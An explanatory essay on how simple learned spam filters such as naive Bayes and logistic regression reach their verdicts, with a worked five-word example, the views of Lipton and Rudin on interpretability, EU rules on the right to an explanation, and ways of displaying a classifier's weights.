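# Explaining the decisions of simple learned classifiers such as spam filters

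## What does a spam filter compute when it rejects a message?

A spam filter is a program that decides whether to deliver each incoming email or set it aside as junk. The classic filters, which researchers and hobbyists built from the late 1990s onwards, learn which words are associated with spam and which with legitimate mail from labelled examples of both. A program like this, which is fitted to labelled examples and assigns each input to a class, is called a classifier. Classifiers built in much the same way sort news stories by topic or loan applications by risk.

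A classic spam filter adds up evidence from the words in a message and compares the total with a threshold. The whole calculation fits on a page, which makes the filter about the easiest learned program to explain. Explaining a decision means telling someone why the filter accepted or rejected a particular message. People usually want an explanation for practical reasons. A freelancer who finds a client's invoice in the junk folder wants to know what was wrong with it, and the mail server's administrator wants to know whether the same thing will happen to the next invoice.

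### From labelled mail to weights

Training starts with labelled mail, messages that a person has already sorted into junk and legitimate. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues used 1,789 such messages, 1,578 junk and 211 legitimate, for their first experiments in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998).

The program then turns each message into features. A feature is one input the classifier uses, here usually whether a given word occurs in the message. Sahami and colleagues recorded each message as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every vocabulary word the message contains and a zero for every one it lacks. This representation, called a bag of words, records which words occur (in some filters, how often) but not their order. "The invoice, not the meeting" and "the meeting, not the invoice" therefore have identical features.

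Most words don't help a filter identify junk. Sahami and colleagues dropped every word that appeared fewer than three times, then kept the 500 features with the highest mutual information, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about whether a message is junk. Besides single words, the candidates included about 35 phrases, such as "FREE!" and "be over 21", and about 20 other features, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu and whether the message had an attachment.

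Training gives each feature a number called its weight. Positive weights push towards spam and negative ones towards legitimate mail. The filter multiplies each feature's value in a new message by its weight to get the feature's contribution. If features are coded as 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a word that is absent, each present word contributes its whole weight and absent words contribute nothing. The filter adds up the contributions and compares the total with a threshold. A classifier that works this way is called linear. The two linear classifiers that matter most for spam, naive Bayes and logistic regression, differ in where their weights come from.

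### Why the evidence adds up

Naive Bayes takes its name from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a message given its class into the probability of a class given the message:

P(spam | message) = P(message | spam) × P(spam) / P(message)

The vertical bar reads "given". P(spam) is the prior probability, the share of spam in all mail before anyone looks at the words. P(message | spam) is the probability that a piece of spam contains exactly this bag of words. The same rule holds with "legitimate" in place of "spam", and dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(message):

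P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P(message | spam) / P(message | legitimate)]

The left side of the equation is the odds that the message is spam. Odds are another way to express a probability, so a probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this bag of words is in spam than in legitimate mail.

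Nobody can estimate that second bracket directly. With 500 yes-or-no features there are 2^500 possible bags of words, a number with 151 digits, and no mail collection can show how often each of them occurs. Naive Bayes gets round the problem by assuming that, within each class, every word turns up independently of the others. The probability of the whole bag is then the product of the probabilities of its parts, and the likelihood ratio falls apart into one ratio per word:

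odds of spam = prior odds × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

A word's ratio is the share of spam messages that contain it divided by the share of legitimate messages that contain it, and both shares come from counting. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another. This assumption is false, since words like "free" and "click" often appear together in advertisements, and the filter therefore counts some of their shared evidence twice.

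The last step is to take natural logarithms, which turn a product into a sum:

log-odds of spam = log of the prior odds + log of ratio 1 + log of ratio 2 + …

A word's weight is the logarithm of its ratio. The weight is positive if the ratio is above 1, negative if it is below 1, and zero if the word is equally common in spam and legitimate mail. Log-odds of zero mean that a message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate.

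### A filter with five words

The filter below is an invented example, small enough to work through by hand. Its prior probability of spam is 0.4, so the prior odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3, and their natural logarithm is −0.41. It rejects a message when spam is more likely than not, which means the log-odds are above zero.

| Word | Probability in spam | Probability in legitimate mail | Ratio | Weight |
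|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | +1.79 |
| winner | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 | +3.00 |
| click | 0.24 | 0.06 | 4 | +1.39 |
| meeting | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| invoice | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1/2 | −0.69 |

This simplified calculation ignores absent words. A full naive Bayes filter over ones and zeros also multiplies by a ratio for each word that a message lacks. Leaving those ratios out makes little difference here, because the ratio for the absence of "invoice" would be 0.94 / 0.88, or about 1.07.

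Now take a message that contains "free", "winner", "click" and "meeting". Its odds of being spam are

2/3 × 6 × 20 × 4 × 1/8 = 40 to 1,

which is a probability of 40/41, or 0.976. In logarithms the same sum reads

−0.41 + 1.79 + 3.00 + 1.39 − 2.08 = 3.69.

The total is above zero, so the filter rejects the message. The word "meeting" lowered the total, but not enough to change the decision. Without it, the odds that the message was spam would have been 320 to 1 instead of 40 to 1.

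The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. For most people, losing a legitimate message is much worse than finding spam in the inbox, so Sahami and colleagues had their filter reject a message only if its probability of being junk was above 99.9%. That threshold equals odds of 999 to 1, or log-odds of about 6.91. With it, the five-word filter would deliver the message above instead of rejecting it, even with the same words and weights. Sahami and colleagues did not think naive Bayes gave very accurate probabilities, because of the independence assumption, but they inspected the values and judged the 99.9% threshold reasonable.

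### Fitting the weights together

Logistic regression ends in the same kind of sum. The difference is that it adjusts all the weights together, by trial and correction. Goodman and Yih (2006), in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, built a filter of this sort that is simple enough to describe in full. Every word in the body or headers is a feature, and repeats count once. To score a message, the filter sums the weights of the words present and converts the sum s into a probability p with the logistic function, p = e^s / (1 + e^s). This is the ordinary conversion from log-odds back to probability, so s plays exactly the role that 3.69 plays above. (Many versions add a constant, the intercept, which takes the place of the prior.)

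All the weights start at zero. The filter goes through the labelled messages one at a time and predicts the probability p that each is spam. If the message is spam, the filter adds 0.02 × (1 − p) to the weight of every word in it, and if the message is legitimate, it subtracts 0.02 × p. The first message has p = 0.5, so the weight of each of its words changes by 0.01. Later, when a spam message already scores 0.976, the filter adds less than 0.0005 to the weight of each word because there is little error to correct. For a legitimate message with the same score, it subtracts almost 0.02.

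Each correction depends on p, and p depends on the weights of all the words in the message. So the weight of "free" depends on what "winner" and "click" already account for, whereas in naive Bayes it depends only on the counts for "free". As a result, a logistic regression weight is no longer the logarithm of a ratio that anyone can check by counting messages.

The method performed well for such a simple one. Goodman and Yih tested it on mail collections from TREC 2005, a public evaluation of spam filters, after the event had ended. At a setting that misfiles one legitimate message in a thousand, it missed 1.72% of the spam in the Enron collection, compared with 1.78% for the next best entry. But they had tuned the filter on that collection. On a second collection, where an outsider ran the filter for them blind, it missed 6.6%, compared with 3.56% for the best entry.

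A decision tree is another kind of simple classifier. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a message's features, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches an end point that gives the verdict. The tree does not compute a sum, and the same word can decide the verdict in one branch and have no effect in another.

### From the first filters to those of 2026

Using words alone, the filter built by Sahami and colleagues caught 94.3% of the junk in a test set of 251 messages, and 97.1% of what it rejected was junk. Adding the phrases and the other hand-picked features raised these figures to 98.3% and 100%. They then tried the filter on one person's mail for a week, a total of 222 messages. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and wrongly rejected three others. Two were news stories about hype in the web search industry. The third was a piece of spam that an acquaintance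 had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...". A bag of words probably could not have done better on that message, since nearly all the words in it were the spammer's.

The idea reached a wide public through the programmer Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Graham said in an interview with Haskins that he had not invented Bayesian filtering, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. He started from about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones and gave each word a spam probability. To calculate it, he divided the word's rate in spam by the sum of its rates in spam and in legitimate mail, after doubling the legitimate count to err on the side of delivery. Without the doubling, this is the ratio from the table in another form, so "free", with a ratio of 6, would get 6/7, or about 0.86.

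Graham kept these values between 0.01 and 0.99 so that a word that had never occurred in one of the two piles could not decide the verdict alone. For each new message, his filter took the fifteen words whose values were furthest from 0.5, combined those values, and treated the message as spam if the result was above 0.9. His formula for combining them again multiplies odds, starting from even prior odds. He reported that the filter, trained and tested on his own mail, missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and rejected no legitimate mail. Training also revealed evidence he would not have thought of, such as the string "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word.

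Open-source projects adopted the method. Goodman and Yih describe one of them, SpamBayes, as based roughly on naive Bayes, with many tweaks. SpamAssassin began instead with hand-written rules, each worth some number of points, and rejected mail whose total exceeded a limit. Graham objected at the time that nobody, including the developer, knows what a "score" means, whereas a probability has a clear meaning even if it is wrong. SpamAssassin later added a learned Bayesian component alongside its rules, and open-source filters have used both points and probabilities ever since.

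Stalwart, an open-source mail server, combines a learned classifier with hand-written rules, according to its current documentation. The classifier is a logistic regression over the words of the subject and body, header properties, the domains of senders and links, and other signals. It needs at least 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages before it can train. One set of weights serves the whole server, and each user's account adds its own, so the same newsletter can be classified as spam for only some users. Stalwart sorts the classifier's probability into seven bands, each worth a fixed number of points between −8 and +8, and adds these to the points from the rules. The verdict depends on the total. The five-word message, at 0.976, would get 8 points, as would a message at 0.86, although the odds that the latter is spam are only about 6 to 1. Graham's 2002 complaint still applies to the total.

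A large language model can now contribute to that sum too. Such a model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of learned numbers arranged in layers, trained on large amounts of text. Stalwart's *LLM classifier* sends the model a message's subject and body with a written instruction, and gets back a category, a level of confidence and a short explanation, which the server copies into a header. By default, "unsolicited" with high confidence adds 3 points and "legitimate" with high confidence subtracts 3. So if the language model labelled the five-word message "legitimate" with high confidence, contrary to the statistical classifier's result, it would only reduce the 8 points to 5. The feature is off unless an administrator turns it on, and the documentation warns of slow mail intake on ordinary hardware and of fees that grow with the volume of mail.

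The largest mailbox providers use more complex models. Google (2023) described Gmail's spam classifier as a Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The company had just replaced the component that turns text into numbers with RETVec, which copes better with the disguised spellings and invisible characters that spammers use. Google reported that the change improved the spam detection rate by 38% and reduced false alarms by 19.4%. A year later Wen (2024), a product director at Google, wrote in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam was blocking 20% more spam than before. Microsoft says in its current documentation that Defender for Office 365, its protection service for business email, classifies threats with large and small language models together with other machine learning. These are all the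 companies' own accounts, and the two Google posts do not give the error rates of the earlier systems used for comparison.

Stalwart's developers also looked at RETVec. Up to version 0.14, their server used a Bayesian classifier that could need hundreds or thousands of database look-ups per message at scale. They replaced it with logistic regression, whose weights fit in about 4 megabytes of memory in the default configuration. *Marginal Gains*, the post announcing the change, says that RETVec mainly suits neural networks and that, for now, logistic regression offers a better balance of simplicity, performance and "operational transparency". The developers still plan to ship a RETVec model in a future release.

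## What would count as an explanation of that decision?

The five-word filter rejected a message containing "free", "winner", "click" and "meeting" because the message's log-odds of being spam came to 3.69. Whether that sentence explains the decision depends on what the person asking wants to know. "Why is this message in the junk folder?" can be at least four different questions, and a correct answer to one may not help with another.

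### Four questions in one

In the plainest sense, an explanation is a description of what the model computed. Here, the filter added the prior to the contributions of the four words and compared the sum with zero. This description is complete, and anyone with the table of weights can check it.

A person may instead want to know what would have changed the verdict, which they can work out from the sum. "Winner" made the largest contribution, but without it the odds of spam would still be 2 to 1 and the filter would still reject the message. Without both "winner" and "click", the odds would be 1 to 2 and the filter would deliver it. The verdict also depends on the threshold, since the filter would have delivered the original message if it had required high enough odds of spam before rejecting one.

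Someone else may ask why training produced these weights, and the answer lies in the training mail. "Winner" has a weight of 3.00 because it was 20 times as common in the spam as in the legitimate mail. A sports club that trained the same program on its own mail would probably get a much lower weight. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model for predicting the risk of dying from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

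Explaining how the filter reached its verdict doesn't establish that the message is spam. Suppose a club secretary writes that the winner of the raffle gets free entry to the next meeting, and asks members to click a link to confirm. That message contains the same four words, so its score is also 3.69 and the filter rejects it. The verdict would be wrong even though the account of the computation was accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the same distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where she notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. The two are easy to confuse because a person who explains why she threw a letter away usually gives reasons for thinking it was junk.

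### One verdict or all of them

A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers how the classifier behaves on all inputs. Both are short for the five-word filter. The sum above is a local explanation, and the table of weights, the prior and the threshold together form a global one. Five words allow only 32 different bags of words, so a reader could list the filter's decision for each one.

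In a linear filter, part of a local explanation carries over to other messages. "Winner" added 3.00 to this message's score and will add 3.00 to the score of the next message that contains it, although the verdict will also depend on the other words. In a decision tree, a word's effect may not carry over, because it depends on the branch. Lipton similarly contrasts linear models with neural networks that classify images. Researchers often explain such a network with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture where a change would most affect the output. The map holds for one picture only, and changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

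### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and plausible if it sounds convincing to the reader. Many explanations have only one of these properties. "The filter rejected this message because it looks like a lottery scam" is plausible but not faithful, because the five-word filter has no feature for lotteries or scams. "The filter rejected this message partly because it contains ff0000" sounds absurd, but it would faithfully describe many decisions by Graham's filter, which had learned that ff0000, the code for bright red, was strong evidence of spam.

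Explanations that come from a second model are often misleading. Rudin imagines a program that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. In the data she has worked with, both features are correlated with race. A surrogate, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate the program's outputs, could therefore reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, even though the program never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin doesn't claim to know whether it did, only that the linear model could not show it. She would rather people called such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

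Written explanations carry the same risk. Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained on explanations from human players, puts the first model's strategy into words. Those words may sound sensible without reflecting how the first model chose its move. Similar caution applies to the short explanation that Stalwart's optional language model writes into a mail header, because a fluent explanation is not evidence of how the model classified the message.

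### What different people need

The recipient of a misfiled invoice mostly wants to know whether the message is spam, and she can often judge that better than the filter. A short local explanation helps her because she can combine it with what she already knows. If she learns that the word "winner" weighed heavily in the decision, and she remembers the raffle, she can conclude that the message isn't spam. Lipton compares a verdict without an explanation to the advice of someone who tells a student to publish a paper at a particular conference and says nothing more.

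A wrongly blocked sender needs to know what to change so that the next message arrives, but a spammer wants to know the same thing. Lipton describes a similar problem in credit scoring. The American company FICO uses logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. An applicant who knows that the score depends on the debt ratio can improve that ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same amount, without becoming any more able to repay. Similarly, a sender can get a better score by replacing "winner" with another word, without changing the message's meaning.

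Engineers need to see the weights, the training data and many decisions together, because they want to fix the filter rather than a single decision. Faithfulness matters most to them, and they can accept a long, ugly explanation. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The large improvements came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and in the team's assumptions, and reprocessing the data.

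A regulator has to judge whether the system treats people lawfully and whether the operator's account of it is true. Lipton gives two conditions for an explanation that a person can contest. It must make claims that could be false, and people must have a way to dispute those claims and change the decision if they are false. "The message contains the word 'winner'" meets the first condition, but "Our systems detected suspicious characteristics" does not. Lipton found little research at the time on contesting decisions.

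### Three senses of transparency

A model that is transparent to begin with might seem to serve all four people better. Lipton distinguishes three meanings that researchers give to "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, learned number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training procedure works and can prove things about where that procedure ends up.

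The five-word filter is simulatable, since its calculation takes one line. If the same filter had a vocabulary of 70,000 words, a message containing 200 different words from it would require about 200 additions, which would take someone 17 minutes at five seconds each. Reading the list of weights once, at one per second, would take more than 19 hours, and nobody would remember it afterwards. Lipton saw this problem in decision trees, where the whole tree can grow much faster than the path that any one input follows. He suggested that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The large filter is still just about simulatable in terms of work, but not in terms of size. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that human limits confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude.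 *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) likewise makes the required simplicity depend on the user, within the limits of human cognition.

Size alone does not harm decomposability. If the large filter uses naive Bayes, anyone can still check each of its 70,000 weights by counting messages. But a feature such as a fragment of a header or a random string from a web address may mean nothing to a reader, even if its weight is correct. Lipton says that anonymous or heavily engineered inputs disqualify a model from being decomposable. He also warns against reading a linear model's weights intuitively. For example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

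Both filters do well on algorithmic transparency. Two people who train a naive Bayes filter on the same mail get the same weights, whether for five words or 70,000. Lipton notes that for linear models more generally, researchers can prove that training converges to a unique solution, and that deep learning had no comparable guarantee when he wrote. Goodman and Yih's filter is slightly less transparent because its corrections build on one another, so the order of the messages affects the result. Every step is still easy to follow.

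Researchers still use Lipton's terms, but not always in his sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same three properties but redefines the last, algorithmic transparency, as having an open mathematical process from input to output. Under that definition, the 70,000-word filter counts as algorithmically transparent regardless of how it was trained. A neural network with published weights arguably does too, since anyone could in principle inspect each multiplication. Lipton asked people who call a model interpretable to say which definition they mean, and this change in meaning is a good reason to do so.

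### Is a simple model its own explanation?

Rudin mainly argues that people should stop explaining black box models in high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because its computation is the explanation, which makes that explanation faithful.

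Her argument against explaining black boxes afterwards starts from the claim that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, people could use it and discard the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. The argument works best against surrogates and less well against partial explanations that aren't meant to replace the model. For example, "Without 'winner' and 'click', the filter would have delivered this message" is entirely true even though it leaves out most of the filter.

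Rudin also argues that opaque models often have no advantage. She reports that, with structured data and meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers, such as deep neural networks, and simple ones, such as logistic regression. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin says that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. She allows that some high-stakes task may require a black box, but says she has never encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

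Lipton disputes that simple models are inherently interpretable. Linear models, rule lists and decision trees can all grow until nobody can follow them, and he thinks a compact neural network could then be more transparent. To perform as well as a deep network, a linear model also often needs inputs that experts have processed heavily, while the network can work on nearly raw data that a reader would recognise. The choice is then between a training procedure that people understand and inputs that they understand. Lipton also sees some value in explanations produced after the decision. He observes that people explain their own decisions this way, and that the process producing the explanation may be separate from the one that made the decision. But he warns that tuning such explanations to please readers may produce "misleading but plausible" ones.

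Rudin and Lipton are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Rudin doesn't treat every linear model as interpretable. She says no single definition can cover all fields, and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. For structured data she recommends sparse models, because people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. Only the five-word filter meets that standard. The 70,000-word filter still gives an exact and faithful sum for each message, which is the property Rudin values, but it is too large for a person to understand as a whole, as Lipton says it would be.

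They do disagree about how often a black box is worth its drawbacks. That is partly a factual question, and the answer may differ by task. Rudin's claim about accuracy concerns structured data, and she grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Mail falls between the two, because words are meaningful features but their order also matters, and a bag of words discards it. Google's published figures don't settle the question for spam because they don't compare its neural filter with a simple one.

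Rudin limits her argument mainly to high-stakes decisions and to troubleshooting. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also separates high-stakes from low-stakes decisions. It counts handwriting recognition and online advertising as low-stakes, and describes high-stakes decisions as those in which even one error could be too many. Most misfiled messages are a nuisance, and the recipient can correct the mistake in seconds. On this view, a mailbox provider may reasonably use a neural filter, though the engineers who maintain it would still have reason to want a simpler one for troubleshooting.

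### What EU law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading ruling is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this account did not match the facts.

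The judges held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. In the terms used above, the explanation has to be faithful. It also has to be concise and intelligible, which rules out a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

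A printout of a spam filter's 70,000 weights would fail this standard, and a list of 200 additions probably would too, although both are perfectly faithful. A sentence about which changes would have reversed the verdict comes much closer to meeting it, but a short explanation is hard to check. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the customer's value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The EU Court of Justice ruled that if a company claims such material is a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

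The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The ruling concerns credit scores and does not mention mail filters. Sending a newsletter to the junk folder would hardly qualify, but silently discarding job applications might.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to high-risk systems in the areas listed in *Annex III*, apart from critical infrastructure. The list includes filtering job applications but not filtering email, so the same naive Bayes program could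 be covered in a personnel department but not on a mail server.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already grants the right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that Article 86 matters only for people who can't rely on the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

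It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems, after a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. But *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the new schedule applies to the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Most of the act has applied since 2 August 2026. One could therefore argue that Article 86 already applies, or that it has no effect until the Chapter III rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

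The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering what spam filters ordinarily do. Article 17 requires hosting services that remove or demote a user's content, or suspend the user's account, to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the provider relied on, the legal or contractual ground for the decision, the ways to appeal and, where relevant, the use of automated means. These restrictions fit posts and videos better than private mail, but online platforms filter spam too.

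The provider does not have to give reasons for its decisions about most of that spam. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the duty to give reasons. Content must meet all three conditions, so the exemption would not usually cover political propaganda from a network of automated accounts, because it isn't commercial. The exemption depends on the content itself, not on the classifier's score. A provider therefore still has to give reasons to the author of a legitimate post that its filter misclassified as spam, but it won't know that the exemption doesn't apply as long as it relies on the filter's classification.

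## Can the explanation be read from the filter's own weights?

For a linear filter it can, in one exact sense: the contributions add up to the score that the filter compares with its threshold. Kononenko (1992), in *Naive Bayesian Classifier and Continuous Attributes*, already counted this among the advantages of naive Bayes. For the message with "free", "winner", "click" and "meeting", the list looks like this:

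| Item | Contribution | Effect on the odds | Odds of spam so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −0.41 | starts at 2/3 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.400 |
| free | +1.79 | × 6 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 |
| winner | +3.00 | × 20 | 80 to 1 | 0.988 |
| click | +1.39 | × 4 | 320 to 1 | 0.997 |
| meeting | −2.08 | ÷ 8 | 40 to 1 | 0.976 |
| Total | 3.69 | | 40 to 1 | 0.976 |

### How to read the list

The sign of a word's contribution shows whether the word raises or lowers the odds of spam, and the size shows by what factor. Each 0.69 doubles the odds, and each -0.69 halves them, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. So "click" multiplies the odds by four, and "meeting" divides them by eight.

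A word's contribution to the score can't be read as a share of the probability, because the same contribution changes the probability by different amounts depending on what was added before it. "Winner" always contributes 3.00. In the table it comes after "free" and raises the probability by 19 percentage points. Directly after the prior it would raise it by 53 points, from 0.400 to 0.930, and after both "free" and "click" by only 6. If a mail program displayed "this word added 53 points", that figure would depend on the order in which the program happened to add the words. Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging over all the orders. Percentages of the score are no better, since "winner", "free" and "click" together make up more than 160% of the total, and the negative contributions of "meeting" and the prior bring it back to 100%.

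Large contributions can also cancel. A message with none of the five words scores −0.41, and a message with only "free" and "meeting" scores about −0.7. The filter delivers both, and the totals are too similar to show that the first message had no evidence from words while the second had strong evidence both for and against spam.

The prior belongs on the list even though it isn't a word. In a message with "winner", "meeting" and "invoice", the word weights add up to +0.23, which would be enough for rejection on their own, but the prior of −0.41 lowers the total to −0.18, so the filter delivers the message. The prior also explains why two servers can classify the same text differently. If 80% of a server's mail were spam, the prior would be +1.39, and every message would score 1.80 higher with no change to any word's weight.

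### Bars and rulers

In *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications*, Szafron, Greiner and colleagues describe a graphical display they built at the University of Alberta for molecular biologists. Their naive Bayes classifier assigned proteins to 14 functional classes using 1,259 text features, such as "inner membrane", and had learned from about 2,500 labelled examples. They used logarithms because people compare sums more easily than products. For example, it is hard to see at a glance whether 2 × 32 × 4 × 32 is larger than 8 × 16 × 8 × 16, but after taking base-2 logarithms, it is easy to see that 1 + 5 + 2 + 5 is smaller than 3 + 4 + 3 + 4.

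The display has five levels of detail. The first shows a bar for each class's probability. The second redraws the bars on a logarithmic scale and divides them into coloured pieces, one for each important feature, one for the prior and one for all the remaining features. The third splits each feature's piece to show the training counts behind it. At the fourth, the user can open the training examples that contain the feature, and at the fifth, the raw data from which the program extracted the features.

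In the worked example, the bar for "transport and binding proteins" is about 45 units long and the bar for "cellular processes" about 43. The scale uses logarithms to base 2, so a difference of 2 means that the first class is about four times as probable. The piece for "inner membrane" is 8.1 units long in the first bar and 5.4 in the second, which favours the first class by 2.7, while another feature favours the second class by 1.0. The reader has to compare each feature's pieces across the two bars, because the length of one piece means little by itself.

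With 1,259 features, the explanation depends heavily on which ones are shown. By default, the program shows the five that most strongly favour the winning class for this protein. Szafron and colleagues replaced them with five that were among the most informative across all proteins. The bars kept their total lengths, but two of the new features were absent from the protein and made almost no difference, while the features that had decided the case were grouped into the remainder. A list can therefore explain a decision poorly even when its contributions add up to the correct total.

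A long piece doesn't necessarily mean a lot of training data either. The feature "magnesium" occurred in only 7 training examples for fatty acid metabolism and 13 for energy metabolism, but its piece was longer for fatty acid metabolism because that class was much smaller and 7 examples were a larger share of it. In the five-word filter, the weight of "winner" also depends on few examples. It is the largest weight because the word is so rare in legitimate mail, but that rarity also means a single message can change it noticeably. In a collection of 1,000 legitimate messages, five would contain "winner", and a sixth would cut the weight from 3.00 to 2.81. One more legitimate message with "free" would cut that word's weight only from 1.79 to 1.77.

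Access to the training data lets users find errors in it as well as understand verdicts. While using the display to explain the classification of a bacterial protein, a colleague of Szafron's found that three yeast proteins in the training set had the wrong labels. This version did not yet let users test what would happen if a feature were absent or if certain training examples were removed. The group's later program, ExplainD, lets users change a feature and see the effect on the verdict, and it works with other additive classifiers, including logistic regression.

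A nomogram shows the whole classifier instead of one decision. It is a chart of parallel rulers that lets people work out a formula without calculating. Doctors already used nomograms for logistic regression when *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier* (Možina, Demšar and colleagues, 2004) adapted them to naive Bayes. Each feature has a ruler that marks how many points each possible value is worth. The user adds up the points and reads the probability off the bottom ruler.

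Their example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Of the 2,201 people on board, 711 survived, so the odds of survival were 0.48. In first class the odds were 203 to 122, or 1.67, so the model gives first class a value of 1.25, the logarithm of 1.67/0.48. The largest value in the model, 1.744 for being female, is scaled to 100 points, which makes first class worth about 70. A child gets slightly less than 50 points, which corresponds to a 52% chance of survival. A child in first class gets about 120 points, which corresponds to 80%.

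On the same scale, the five-word filter would give "winner" 100 points, "free" 60, "click" 46, "invoice" −23 and "meeting" −69. The message totals 137 points, and the ruler at the bottom would show 0.976 at that mark and 0.4 at zero. The chart would fit on an index card, and a person could use it to classify any message without a computer.

Možina and colleagues also draw a confidence interval around each value, which the plain list of contributions lacks, so a reader can see which weights rest on little data. For a woman in first class, they put the probability of survival between 0.87 and 0.92 with 95% confidence. The data analysis program Orange still offers these charts for both naive Bayes and logistic regression, with ten features by default, according to its *Nomogram* documentation.

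Zero can mean different things on these charts. In the naive Bayes version, it means that a feature's value is unknown. In the usual version for logistic regression, one value of each feature is set to zero and the others are measured from it. Suppose the five-word filter also counted absent words, as a full naive Bayes filter does. The presence of "free" would add 1.79 and its absence would subtract 0.31. Setting absence to zero and presence to 2.10, and moving the −0.31 into the constant, would leave every message's score unchanged but make "free" look more important. The contributions are exact only relative to the chosen zero point, so a display should include an explanation of what zero means.

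### What working filters show

Graham published the word lists behind several of his filter's verdicts. The filter uses only fifteen words per message, so a list of those fifteen includes every word that affected the verdict. In one unusual piece of spam, seven of the words pointed to spam and eight to legitimate mail. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a spam probability of 0.99, while "shortest" and "mandatory" each had 0.047. The combined probability was 0.9027, just above the filter's spam threshold of 0.9.

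Converting Graham's numbers to log-odds shows how close the decision was. The seven spam words add up to about +21.5 and the eight innocent ones to about −19.3. One of the seven was "enter", worth +2.3, which he calls "a genuine miss" because the word usually comes from unsubscribe instructions but was used innocently here. If "enter" had added nothing, the total would have been about zero and the filter would have let the spam through. The filter therefore made the right decision partly for a bad reason, which can be seen only from the list of words.

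His more typical example shows a weakness of short lists. All fifteen words had a probability of 0.99, but so did other words in the message, and the filter had used the first fifteen it found. The list accurately records the calculation, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that these words mattered more than the ones left out.

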